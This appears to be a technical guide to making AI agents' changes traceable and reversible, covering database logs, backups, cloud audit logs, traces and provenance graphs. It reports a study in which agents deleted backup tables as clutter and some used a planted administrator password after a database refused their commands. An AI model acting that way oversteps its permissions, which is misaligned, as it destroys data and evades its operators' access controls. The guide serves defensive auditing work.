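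The minimum backup followed each vendor's instructions. For PostgreSQL it was a full backup with an archive of the write-ahead log, and for MySQL and MariaDB it was an export of the shop's data with the binary log. Kaya and colleagues made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake. The zeros therefore show that the instructions work, but they don't measure how much later work a restore would erase. Restoring MySQL and MariaDB also left in place an administrator account that one mistake had created, because the export didn't include accounts.

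In the other part, agents running on six small open-weight models carried out 9,468 trials on nine database and data-storage systems. The tasks included freeing disk space and cleaning up test data, with hazards that the instructions didn't mention. In the main comparison, with default settings and no extra backup, each system had 432 trials:

| System | Trials with loss before recovery | Trials with permanent loss | Permanent loss of original rows |
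|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |

The last column matters because 215 of the 392 permanent losses affected only a backup copy of the orders table, stored beside the original. In one task, the agent had to remove everything not on a list, and the backup was not on the list.

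Cassandra did so well because it saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. By default, ClickHouse can restore a dropped table for only 480 seconds, so a team that noticed the loss the next morning would be too late. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery tests for these two systems after seeing the first results, and ran them within seconds of the damage.

The test setup explains MySQL's result. MySQL's binary log is on by default and contains full row images, but the experimenters switched off logging while they loaded the data and deleted the existing log before each trial. To rebuild a table by replaying a log, a database needs either the insert events that first filled the table or a backup made after the data was loaded, and here it had neither. Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that a real server with its whole history in the log could recover more. But many real servers will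 have a similar gap, because MySQL deletes old log files.

If an agent removes rows with `DELETE`, the shop could restore them without replaying the log from the beginning. MySQL's default log contains a full before-image of each deleted row, even if nobody logged the original load, and the shop could turn those events into `INSERT` statements. The study didn't test this method, so its MySQL figures probably overstate the loss for a shop that can write inverse SQL. The method wouldn't help with `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE`, because MySQL doesn't log the old rows for those statements.

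Cassandra's snapshots have the opposite strength. They undid 82 of the 83 losses in the main trials across the default and restricted accounts. The remaining loss came from an `UPDATE`. A shop would be best protected by taking a snapshot before any operation on a whole table and recording row events for everything else.

Restricted accounts can make damage easier to undo even when they fail to prevent it. In the disk-space task, the restricted accounts could not run `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`. After a refusal, agents used `DELETE` to remove rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. With full before-images, the shop could restore those rows.

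The loss rates are rough. The models were much weaker than current commercial ones, and the 432 trials for each system came from only 36 task prompts. The layout of the test data also inflated Valkey's losses, since 23 of the 57 came from commands that were meant for the test data but emptied the live data. No person independently checked the automatic scoring. The recovery features are more certain than the rates because they follow from how each system works.

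### Triggers and versioned tables

A trigger, like the one that fills the shop's price log, can save old and new values regardless of the replica identity or row-image setting. But it slows every write, someone has to install it on each table, and a table's owner can switch it off.

Some databases, including MariaDB and SQL Server, offer system-versioned tables, in which the server keeps every earlier version of a row and the period when it was current. This MariaDB query would list the prices just before the agent's run:

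`SELECT id, price FROM products FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-12-05 14:00:00';`

A row-by-row history is the easiest kind to query, but it doesn't show who made a change unless the table has a column for that.

Triggers usually write to a table in the same database, and a versioned table keeps its history there too. This is risky, as the 215 lost backup copies in the LibreDB study show, because an agent with enough permissions may delete the history as clutter or to save space. A CDC stream can send its events to another machine under an account that the agent cannot use. A good setup for the shop would keep the trigger on the product table, where old prices are needed most, and send row events from every table to separate storage.

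### Linking row events to the agent's run

The event for row 5310 contains the transaction identifier T9 but nothing that connects it to run 41, and the agent shares its account with other jobs. The shop needs to put a correlation identifier in the transaction. Several systems carry this same value so that their records of one action can be matched.

The method that works with most databases is to add a row to an ordinary table in the same transaction:

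```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO agent_actions (run, call) VALUES (41, 'e4');
UPDATE products SET price = ROUND(price * 0.9, 2)
  WHERE tag LIKE 'clear%';
COMMIT;
```

The stream then contains 1,201 events with the same transaction identifier, and one of them identifies the run and the tool call. In Aurora DSQL, the row that produces this event will never appear in the stream if the script deletes it before committing.

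PostgreSQL can also write the identifier to its log without a table, using the function `pg_logical_emit_message`. The program that reads the stream must be set to receive these messages. In MySQL, the script can put the identifier in a comment inside the SQL statement. If the setting `binlog_rows_query_log_events` is turned on (it is off by default), MySQL stores the original statement with the row events. Some database clients remove comments before sending a statement, so the shop should check that the identifier reaches the log.

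Bemi, an open-source tool built on Debezium, combines PostgreSQL row events with details from the application, such as the user and the web request. Its suggested uses include reversing every change made by one request, which is close to what the shop wants for one agent run. The application must send those details through Bemi's add-ons for database libraries. A shell script that connects directly to the database would bypass these add-ons, so its row events would not be linked to a run.

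The shop can prevent such omissions with a trigger that rejects any change from `shop_batch` without a run identifier. In PostgreSQL, the script would set the identifier with `SET LOCAL`, which lasts only until the transaction ends. A plain `SET` lasts as long as the connection, so if another program reused that connection, the log could show an employee's edit as the agent's.

A required run number can still be false, because any program that uses the shared account can enter any number. A separate database account for the agent makes this harder, but agents don't always use their own account. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table and gave agents restricted accounts. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent found the password and used it successfully, usually after the database had refused a command. Changes made this way would appear under the administrator's name, probably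 without a run number. So when the shop lists what run 41 changed, it should also check every unlabelled change made during the run, whichever account made it.

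## Using cloud and online-service audit logs

The shop runs its own database, so it can add triggers and require run numbers. It can't do that inside a cloud storage service or an office suite that another company runs. For those, it relies on the provider's audit log, which records requests to the service and the identities used to make them.

The provider writes this log outside the agent's process, so it could still have an entry for the price-list upload even if the harness's log left it out. An agent with ordinary permissions can't edit that entry. But many providers don't log uploads unless the customer asks them to.

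### What an entry contains

CloudTrail is the audit log of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an entry records who sent a request, the IP address and program they used, the time the request finished, the action, its parameters and the service's response. If the request failed, the entry includes an error code, so the log also covers changes the agent attempted but couldn't make.

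CloudTrail normally omits a request's parameters or response if they exceed 100 kilobytes. A request that changes thousands of items could therefore appear in the log without its list of items. Entries can also arrive late and in any order, so an investigator has to sort them by time. When CloudTrail delivers an entry late or corrects one, it adds a note with the reason.

Some requests do not take effect immediately. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* gives the example of moving a bucket, a container for stored files, to another location. The log has one entry for the request and separate entries for the start and end of the move.

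A standing rule can make changes without a separate request for each one. If an agent sets a rule that deletes files after seven days, Google's log would contain the change to the bucket's settings but not the deletions. According to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail will begin recording the actions of such rules on December 21, 2026, for customers who already log operations on individual files.

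The log also covers only requests that go through the provider's own interface. If the shop rented its database from AWS, the script would send its 1,200 updates over an ordinary database connection, and CloudTrail would not list them.

### Defaults, delays and retention

Cloud providers usually separate changes to settings, such as who may open a bucket, from operations on content, such as uploading a file. AWS and Google record changes to settings automatically. Operations on content are far more common, so both companies leave most of them out until the customer turns on logging for them, which can cost extra. The default logs are therefore more useful for tracing an agent that manages servers than one that edits files, because they would miss most of the file edits.

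The main defaults below come from AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*, GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* and the documentation of Microsoft's audit service, Purview:

| Provider | On by default | Customer must switch on | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Changes to settings, in a list named Event history | Operations on content; a "trail" that copies entries to the customer's storage | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | 90 days in Event history; as long as the customer likes in a trail |
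| Google Cloud | Changes to settings; operations on content in BigQuery, its data-analysis service | Operations on content in other services | No figure given | 400 days for changes to settings; 30 days for operations on content, adjustable from 1 to 3,650 days in a project |
| Microsoft 365 | Standard audit records | Premium audit, through a more expensive license | 30 minutes to 24 hours (2024 figure) | 180 days for Standard; up to 1 year for Premium, or 10 years with an add-on |
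| GitHub, for large organizations | Actions by agents, such as opening a request to merge code | Streaming of prompts, responses and tool calls (public preview) | No figure given | 180 days |

Because of these delays, an investigator who finds no log entry ten minutes after an upload can't conclude that the upload never happened. An organization using Google Cloud or GitHub can make a test change and time how long its log entry takes to appear.

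Event history covers one AWS region at a time, so an investigator may have to search several. Microsoft's Premium service keeps records from its email, file-sharing and identity services for a year by default, but other records for only 180 days. Microsoft explains that the longer period also depends on the license of the account that performed the action. If the shop gives its agent a separate account with a cheaper license, the agent's records could expire while those of human employees remain.

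AWS closed CloudTrail Lake, a service for storing and searching audit events, to new customers on May 31, 2026, though older guides may still recommend it. AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change* directs new customers to CloudWatch, an AWS monitoring service.

### The price-list upload

Suppose the shop keeps its price list in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. CloudTrail classes an upload as a data event, meaning an operation on content. AWS's *Logging data events* says that trails don't include data events by default. Event history never includes them, even if the customer has turned them on for a trail, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. With the default settings, the shop would find no entry for the upload.

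If a trail had been logging data events for this bucket, it would contain an entry like the one below. The values are invented, and the layout follows a sample in AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail data event log file examples for S3 Tables*, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-05T14:02:41Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "PutObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
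    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/PricingAgent/run-41"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "192.0.2.10",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.18.5",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "shop-files",
    "key": "pricelist.csv"
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "x-amz-version-id": "v8Example"
  }
}
```

The time falls between the harness's events e7 and e8, and the version identifier should match the new one in e8. Together, the two logs are good evidence that run 41 uploaded this file.

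The entry doesn't contain the old or new prices. It also doesn't show whether there was an earlier list, because `PutObject` can create a file or replace one. The shop needs the previous file, which S3 keeps only if someone has switched on object versioning for the bucket.

Google Cloud's default log would also omit the same upload. Once the shop turns on logging for data writes, the harness can attach up to four labels to a request by adding headers such as `x-goog-custom-audit-run: 41`. Google copies the labels into the audit entry, so the shop can link the entry directly to the run.

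The shop may also want to log reads to find out who downloaded the wrong list. This won't work for a public file on Google Cloud, because the audit log doesn't track access to public objects.

Audit logs can record even less about messages. If the agent had sent its announcement through Amazon SNS, a service that distributes messages to subscribers, CloudTrail could record the time, the sender and a message identifier. But in AWS's sample entry, the text `HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS` replaces both the subject and the message. The shop would need its harness's log to find out what the agent had announced.

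### Where to find the earlier state

Like a command log, an audit log usually doesn't record what a file contained before it was replaced. A storage service can carry out an upload without reading the old file, and copying every replaced file into the log would take up a lot of space. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft's records of some administrative changes, which include a property's previous value as well as its new one.

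The old value of a setting, such as the rules on who can open a bucket, may be in an earlier log entry, just as an earlier after-image can supply a database row's old value. But Event history would not contain the entry for rules that someone set four months ago.

A configuration history makes this easier. AWS Config, a separate service that the customer must switch on, saves a description of a resource's settings when they change. The shop could compare the descriptions from before and after the agent's request, then restore the old rules. Google's Cloud Asset Inventory is similar. Both services record settings, not file contents, so neither would have the old price list.

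### Who made the request?

Like the shop's database, an audit log identifies the account behind a request but not always who or what used it. If the shop had given the agent the sales manager's access token, every entry would show the manager's account. The IP address or program name might suggest that the agent made a request, but the manager could use the same computer and program.

This arrangement is common because it is convenient. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* describes agents that inherit the permissions of the employee who deploys them, since setting up narrower permissions for each agent is tedious.

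Giving all agents one shared account causes the opposite problem. *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?* (Ellin, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to list some storage buckets. CloudTrail records the request under a name like `agentcore-bot`, without identifying the employee. Ellin writes for Teleport, which sells a product for this problem, but the problem is real.

An investigator needs to know which person, agent and run were behind an action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what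 that person delegated and let people contest it afterwards.

AWS customers can record all three with features that predate most agents. A program can temporarily take on a role (a named set of permissions) and name the session. In the sample entry, the role is `PricingAgent` and the session is `run-41`. An administrator can also require a `sourceIdentity`, which identifies the original user and appears in the entry for each action in the session, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. The shop would use this field to identify the sales manager. The harness should start the session itself so the agent can't choose these values.

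In 2025 and 2026, providers introduced more fields for agents and delegated access. Some of them involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools:

| Field | What it identifies | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AWS `invokedByDelegate` | The AWS account of an outside company using temporary access that the customer has delegated | Which of that company's agents or employees acted |
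| AWS MCP session identifier | The session in which an agent called a tool through AWS's own MCP server | Which person gave the instruction, unless the identity fields show it |
| AWS `CalledViaAWSMCP` | A request to an AWS service that came through that server | Whether a request without the marker came from a person or from an agent using another route |
| GitHub `actor_is_agent`, `agent_session_id` and `user` | An agent's action, its session and the person who initiated it | What the person asked for |

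The entry for a call through AWS's MCP server contains an exact copy of the call's parameters, so it is easy to compare with the harness's log. AWS removes the prefix from the tool's name, so a tool that the agent calls as `aws___retrieve_skill` appears in CloudTrail as `retrieve_skill`, which can cause errors when a program matches the two logs. The sample entry is a data event, so the shop should check that its trail includes data events. Similarly, Google's MCP servers write audit entries only after the customer turns on audit logging.

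The `CalledViaAWSMCP` marker is in the `additionalEventData` field, and an AWS workshop shows how to use it to list an agent's requests. But the shop's agent can also run the ordinary AWS command-line program through the shell. Requests made that way wouldn't pass through the MCP server, so their log entries would have no marker, and an administrator who searched only for marked entries would miss them.

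Similarly, GitHub may be unable to tell when another company's agent is using an employee's personal token. A separate token for each agent would help, because GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a token identifier among an event's fields.

None of these identity fields contains the instruction. An audit log can connect the upload to the sales manager, but the harness's log is needed to show that the manager asked for 200 discounts. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* notes that GitHub's audit log omits prompts that users send to Copilot locally. But a feature announced in GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) lets some large organizations stream Copilot agents' prompts, responses and tool calls to their own log system, including those from code editors. GitHub limits each streamed record to 1 megabyte and marks any that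 it has shortened.

### Checklist before an agent receives credentials

1. **List what the agent can change.** For each service, find out whether the default log covers those requests. Switch on the missing types for the buckets and message services that the agent can reach. Filters can limit the cost by leaving out other buckets or types of request.
2. **Give the agent its own identity.** Use a separate role or token with only the permissions it needs. Have the harness add the run number and the name of the person who gave the instruction, through a session name, a source identity or a custom header.
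3. **Protect the log from the agent.** Don't let its account stop logging, change the log settings or delete stored entries. In AWS, a company with several accounts can create a trail for the whole organization, which individual accounts can't modify or delete. Switch on integrity validation, which detects changes to log files after delivery.
4. **Keep entries long enough.** Choose a period longer than the shop might take to notice a mistake, subject to any legal limits. Copy entries elsewhere if the provider deletes them sooner, and check whether the agent's license shortens the period.
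5. **Save the earlier state separately.** Switch on a configuration history for settings and object versioning for files. If a service offers neither, have the harness copy the old content before each change.
6. **Test with the agent's own credentials.** Upload a harmless file, replace it and change one setting. Time how long the entries take to appear, check that they contain the right run number, and restore the old file and setting. Then try to stop the log from the agent's account, and confirm that the provider refuses.

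## Using agent traces as a record of changes

An audit log lists requests to one service, but not the model calls that led to them. A trace can show both in order. It is a timed record of one run, in which each operation, such as a model call or tool call, is recorded as a span. Every span has a start time, an end time and usually a parent span that contains it, so a program can draw the run as a tree. In freeCodeCamp's example, the trace of an order on a shopping website shows which internal services the site called to complete it.

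Developers collect traces mainly to find out why software is slow, expensive or failing. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and the trace shows whether the model or a tool caused the delay. Many teams therefore already have a list of their agents' tool calls. This list is a good guide to what happened, but it usually lacks the information needed to undo an agent's changes.

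### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes software for producing traces and conventions for naming what they contain. Its conventions for generative AI cover several operations, and these spans matter most here:

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes | Recorded only on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model | Standing instructions, messages, tool definitions |
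| `chat` | One model call | Model; amount of text read and written, in tokens; why the model stopped | Messages to and from the model |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name and type; call identifier; type of error, if any | Arguments and result |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines agent spans, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the tool span. Developers often run tools from their own code, which automatic tracing may not cover, so OpenTelemetry encourages them to add tool spans by hand. If a trace has no span for a tool call, the tool may still have run without anyone adding the span.

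Both documents have the status "Development", so names and structures can still change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for the current version. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that this repository had the same status and no official release as of August 21. In October, Fngi's *Day 29｜展望* (2026) still described the conventions as unstable. Developers use them despite this, and in November OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) described a team of agents that writes new tracing code to follow them.

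Fngi warns that if an update renames an attribute, dashboards that use the old name can miss part of the data without showing an error. A search of old traces can fail in the same way, giving an investigator a list of file edits that looks complete but has some missing. Two tools in the same company may also use different names, because OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tracing code to keep their old version as the default until a user opts in to the new one. Fngi suggests converting the names to one standard on export and regularly checking that the dashboards still cover everything.

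### The discount run as a span tree

With the default settings, the trace of run 41 might look like this:

```
invoke_agent pricing-agent       14:00:10 - 14:02:55
|-- chat                         14:00:10 - 14:01:30
|-- execute_tool edit_file       14:01:30 - 14:01:31
|-- chat                         14:01:31 - 14:02:05
|-- execute_tool shell           14:02:05 - 14:02:08
|-- chat                         14:02:08 - 14:02:40
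|-- execute_tool shell           14:02:40 - 14:02:42
|-- chat                         14:02:42 - 14:02:50
|-- execute_tool post_message    14:02:50 - 14:02:51
`-- chat                         14:02:51 - 14:02:55
```

One of the two `shell` spans is the script that changed 1,200 prices, and the other is the upload of the price list. Nothing in the default trace distinguishes them except their times. Turning on content capture, the setting that adds messages, arguments and results, fills in some of what the shop needs:

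| What the shop needs | Default trace | With content capture |
|---|---|---|
| Order and timing of the calls | Yes | Yes |
| Parent | The agent's run | The agent's run |
| Arguments | No | The diff for the pricing file, both shell commands and the chat message |
| Old values | No | Only the lines of the pricing file that the diff removed |
| Effects inside the shell command | No | Only what the script printed |
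| Proof that the database committed the change | No | No |

Every tool span in this trace has the same parent, so the tree doesn't connect the script to the faulty edit that made it go wrong. A reader can guess the connection from the order of the spans, whereas the shop's event log stores a pointer from each event to its cause.

A span that ends without an error shows only that the harness received exit status 0, not that the database committed the changes. A badly written script can return 0 even after the database has rejected its changes. The database's row events cover only committed changes, so they show whether the commit happened.

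### How traces lose changes

Sampling causes the largest losses. To save money, a tracing system can keep a random share of runs and discard the rest. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, says that most tracing systems capture only a fraction of all traces. A repair needs the traces of the particular runs that did the damage, and sampling may have discarded them. Sampling does little harm when measuring average speed, because a tenth of the runs gives a good estimate.

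Suppose an agent damages data in 5 runs and the system keeps each run with probability *p* = 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all 5 is

*p*⁵ = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. The chance that it keeps none of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even a system that keeps 99% of runs has about a 5% chance of missing at least one of the five.

Sampling rules help preserve damaging runs only if something marks those runs as unusual. Some systems wait until a run has ended and then keep every run that was slow or had an error. That rule wouldn't select the discount run, because the script finished in three seconds with exit status 0. Other systems decide at the start of a span, when even less information is available. Of a tool span's attributes, OpenTelemetry lists only the operation type as one that tracing code should supply early enough for a sampling decision. A rule could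 therefore favor tool calls in general, but the command might not be available when the rule is applied.

Content capture is off by default because prompts and arguments take up a lot of space and may contain passwords or customer data. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. Tracing code may let developers supply a function, or hook, to upload the content, and should call it even for runs that sampling discards.

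Such a hook could save the shop's commands for every run, because the model's messages include its tool calls and the next request includes their results. But hooks are optional, and the conventions don't yet define a common way to record the references. The messages also contain nothing about the 1,200 rows unless the script prints them.

Even if the script did print every old price, the trace might not keep them all. OpenTelemetry warns that captured content may exceed a platform's size limits, and it allows tracing code to shorten individual messages while keeping the surrounding JSON valid. Suppose the script prints one 30-byte line for each of the 1,200 products, 36 kilobytes in all, and the limit is 15 kilobytes. The trace would then contain only 500 of the old prices, and a repair program could read it without any error.

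Teams also often keep traces for only days or weeks, because old traces are of little use for debugging and storage costs money. If a pricing mistake is discovered at the end of the quarter, its trace may already be gone.

Other losses happen while the agent is running. Tracing code normally exports a span only after the operation has ended, so if the harness crashes during `reprice.sh`, the script's span is never exported. An event log avoids this by saving the intended action before the call. Finished spans usually wait in memory until the code sends them in a batch, and a crash can destroy those too. If the monitoring service is unreachable and the queue fills up, the code drops spans and lets the agent continue. Dropping spans is the right choice for monitoring, since few businesses would stop work because a dashboard was down, but when the spans serve as a change record, the harness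 should hold back the call instead.

### What platforms offer

Traces have become easier to collect from commercial agents. Anthropic put trace export for its Claude Platform in public beta in October 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the sources as Claude Managed Agents, the Messages API (which developers' programs use to call the models) and the company's code libraries. Customers can send the traces to an observability platform, a service for storing and searching them. In November, Anthropic added MLflow, an open-source project, as a supported destination (Daws, 2026, *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*).

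Coding agents differ in what they export. In May, OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* listed traces for Copilot in the VS Code editor, but only log events and metrics for Codex. Claude Code's traces are in beta and off by default. Users must set two variables to turn them on.

Those two variables are not enough to capture the commands. A shop that set only those two would have a trace of run 41 without `./reprice.sh` in it. Comet makes Opik, an open-source platform for examining agent traces, and its setup instructions for Claude Code include three more settings that record prompts and the inputs and outputs of tools. Recording the model's replies requires another beta feature, which isn't generally available in interactive sessions.

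Developers can first look at agent traces in the Aspire Dashboard, a free open-source viewer that runs in a container on their own machine. It shows the span tree and, if the agent exports its content, shows the prompts, replies and tool calls like a chat. OpenTelemetry recommends it for local development and debugging, so it is convenient for checking which details an agent exports before choosing permanent storage.

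Some exports are closer to an action log. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* explains how organizations can send prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document references from Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook to a collector, a receiving program they run themselves. They decide how long to keep the data, so short retention is no longer a problem, but a tool's input may still contain only the new value of a spreadsheet cell.

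### Passing the trace identifier to other systems

The shop should keep its traces for context and send every call that can change something to an unsampled event log. It can use the trace identifier as a correlation identifier to link the traces, the event log, and the database and cloud records.

Programs usually pass this identifier along in a value named `traceparent`, which web requests carry as a header. OpenObserve, another monitoring company, lists its main parts as the trace identifier, the identifier of the parent span and a flag for sampling. For the script's span, it might be:

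`00-7c1e04a95b3d4f6e8a20d91c3b57e642-5310a4c2e7f09b18-00`

The first `00` is the format version, and the last `00` means that the sender may not have kept the trace. The event log and the database can both store the identifier, so an investigator can match their entries even if no trace exists.

The shop would pass it on in these steps:

1. The harness saves the trace and span identifiers in event e4, before it runs the script.
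2. It starts the script with the whole value in an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives from whatever started it. The variable's name is `TRACEPARENT`.
3. The script reads the variable and writes the identifiers to the database in the same transaction as the price changes.
4. For the upload, the harness puts the trace identifier in a field that the provider copies into its audit log.

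The third step adds two columns to the row that the script already inserts to link its changes to the run:

```sql
INSERT INTO agent_actions (run, call, trace_id, span_id)
  VALUES (41, 'e4', '7c1e04a95b3d4f6e8a20d91c3b57e642',
          '5310a4c2e7f09b18');
```

Like an entry in the price log, this row is proof that the transaction committed.

For the fourth step, the shop can put the trace identifier in a custom audit header on Google Cloud, or after the run number in the session name on AWS, because an ordinary `traceparent` header may not appear in an audit log.

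The link to the script is the most likely to break. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* specifies how to pass the value to a new process, but the method is not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Help us stabilize environment variable context propagation* (September 2026) explains that, without a shared method, spans from a shell and the programs it starts can end up in separate traces. Claude Code also does not pass its own export settings to programs that its Bash tool starts, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. A script that produces spans therefore needs its own settings to send them to the same place.

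OpenObserve lists other places where the identifier gets lost, including background threads, programs that take jobs from a queue, and proxies that strip headers. Google Cloud points out that the application has to pass the identifier on itself when no suitable library does so. If `reprice.sh` queued the price changes for another program to make later, the shop would have to store the identifier with each job.

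The trace identifier should not replace the run number, because one session can produce several traces. Claude Code records the work for each user prompt as a separate trace, so a follow-up request to "update the banner too" would start a new one. The conversation identifier can link these traces. Honeycomb, a commercial observability platform, requires it on every span in a conversation.

To test the whole chain, the shop can set the trace sampling rate to zero and have the agent change the price of one test product and upload a test file. The trace identifier should appear in the event log, the row events and the cloud audit log, even though the observability platform will have no trace of the run.

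## Joining the records into a provenance graph

A trace identifier can match the shop's records of a single call, but it doesn't show which later steps used that call's results. A provenance graph stores those links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, contrasts such a graph with a flat transcript, which only lists events in order.

### The W3C PROV model

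The usual vocabulary for these graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. A run of `reprice.sh` is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. In PROV, this can be a person, an organization or a program, so the sales manager is an agent too.

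The "fixed aspects" matter for anything that changes. Row 5310 at $19.95 and row 5310 at $17.96 are two entities, just as W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two.

Five relations connect the nodes, each pointing from an effect back to something it depended on. An activity `used` an entity, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` the activity that produced it. An entity `wasDerivedFrom` another if someone made it from the other or by updating the other. An activity `wasAssociatedWith` an agent that had a role in it. An agent `actedOnBehalfOf` another agent that gave it authority and keeps some of the responsibility.

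These are the main edges for the discount run, with the record that supplies each one:

| Edge | Source |
|---|---|
| Edit call e2 `used` the instruction e1 | Event log |
| New pricing file `wasGeneratedBy` edit call e2 | Event log |
| Script run e4 `used` the new pricing file | Kernel record of file reads |
| Script run e4 `used` row 5310 at $19.95 | Row event |
| Row 5310 at $17.96 `wasGeneratedBy` script run e4 | Row event, plus the call number saved in the same transaction |
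| Row 5310 at $17.96 `wasDerivedFrom` row 5310 at $19.95 | Old and new values in the row event |
| `pricelist.csv` `wasGeneratedBy` script run e4 | Kernel record of file writes |
| Upload e7 `used` `pricelist.csv` | Upload command in the event log |
| Stored price list `wasGeneratedBy` upload e7 | Event log and cloud audit log |
| Chat message `wasGeneratedBy` the posting call | Event log |
| Each call `wasAssociatedWith` pricing agent, run 41 | Event log |
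| Pricing agent, run 41 `actedOnBehalfOf` the sales manager | Instruction e1 |

No single record contains the whole list. The last edge is also a different kind from most of the others. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping one graph of who delegated authority to whom and a separate graph of where content came from. The shop can store both in one table if it labels each edge with its type. An investigator can then see that the agent acted for the sales manager without concluding that the manager wrote the faulty rule.

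### Asking what caused a price and what a run touched

The shop can build the graph with the Python library prov, or store it in a database table with the columns `effect`, `relation` and `cause`. This query then finds everything that might have contributed to the wrong price:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE causes(item) AS (
  VALUES ('row 5310 at 17.96')
  UNION
  SELECT edges.cause FROM edges
  JOIN causes ON edges.effect = causes.item
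)
SELECT item FROM causes;
```

The links lead from the row back to the sales manager's instruction, as the pointers in the event log do, but the query also returns the data that each step used, such as the pricing file. If an employee corrected the pricing file at 14:10, the correction wouldn't appear among the causes, because it would have produced a later version that the script never read.

To find out what run 41 touched, the shop searches in the other direction, from the run to the calls associated with it and then to the entities those calls generated. The results include the pricing file, the 1,200 rows, `pricelist.csv`, the stored price list and the chat message. Deleted files need a separate PROV relation, `wasInvalidatedBy`, or the search will miss them. If the search continues past the run's own calls, it also finds later work that used these items, such as a newsletter made from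 the price list.

### What PROV-AGENT adds

Plain PROV represents a model call as a generic activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for the parts of an agent's work. An `AIModelInvocation` is one model call. It uses a `Prompt` and an `AIModel`, which holds the model's name, provider and settings, and it generates `ResponseData`. An `AgentTool` is one execution of a tool, and PROV's relation `wasInformedBy` links it to the model calls it relied on.

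With these types, the shop's graph would include a model call between the instruction and the file edit. An investigator could then read that call's prompt to see whether anyone had told the model how the shop tags clearance products.

To record a tool, a developer adds one line above its function, and the software saves the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the model does the same for prompts and responses. This is convenient, but it only covers code the developer can change, so it has the usual gap of not recording what shell commands do internally.

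Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that mimics metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, another program scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can affect many layers. The researchers traced a surprising decision about layer 2 back to the exact prompt and response. With other queries, they traced a decision back to the first sensor data or forward to the last layer.

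The demonstration shows that one graph supports both backward and forward queries about agents and ordinary programs. But the live connection to the printer's sensors was still in development, and Souza and colleagues report no figures for overhead or for how many links were missing from the graph.

### Recording a whole machine

Whole-system provenance records processes, files and often network connections from inside the operating system, so the monitored programs don't need to be changed. An early example, BackTracker (2003), let an administrator start from a suspicious file or process and trace system calls back to the intruder's entry point.

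*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a prototype storage system that records the history of its files. Some of its first results were baffling. After `sort a > b`, the history of file `b` included `mount`, a program for attaching disks, because a standard Linux library had read a list of attached disks that `mount` had written earlier. The link was correct but useless to someone who only wanted to know where the sorted text came from.

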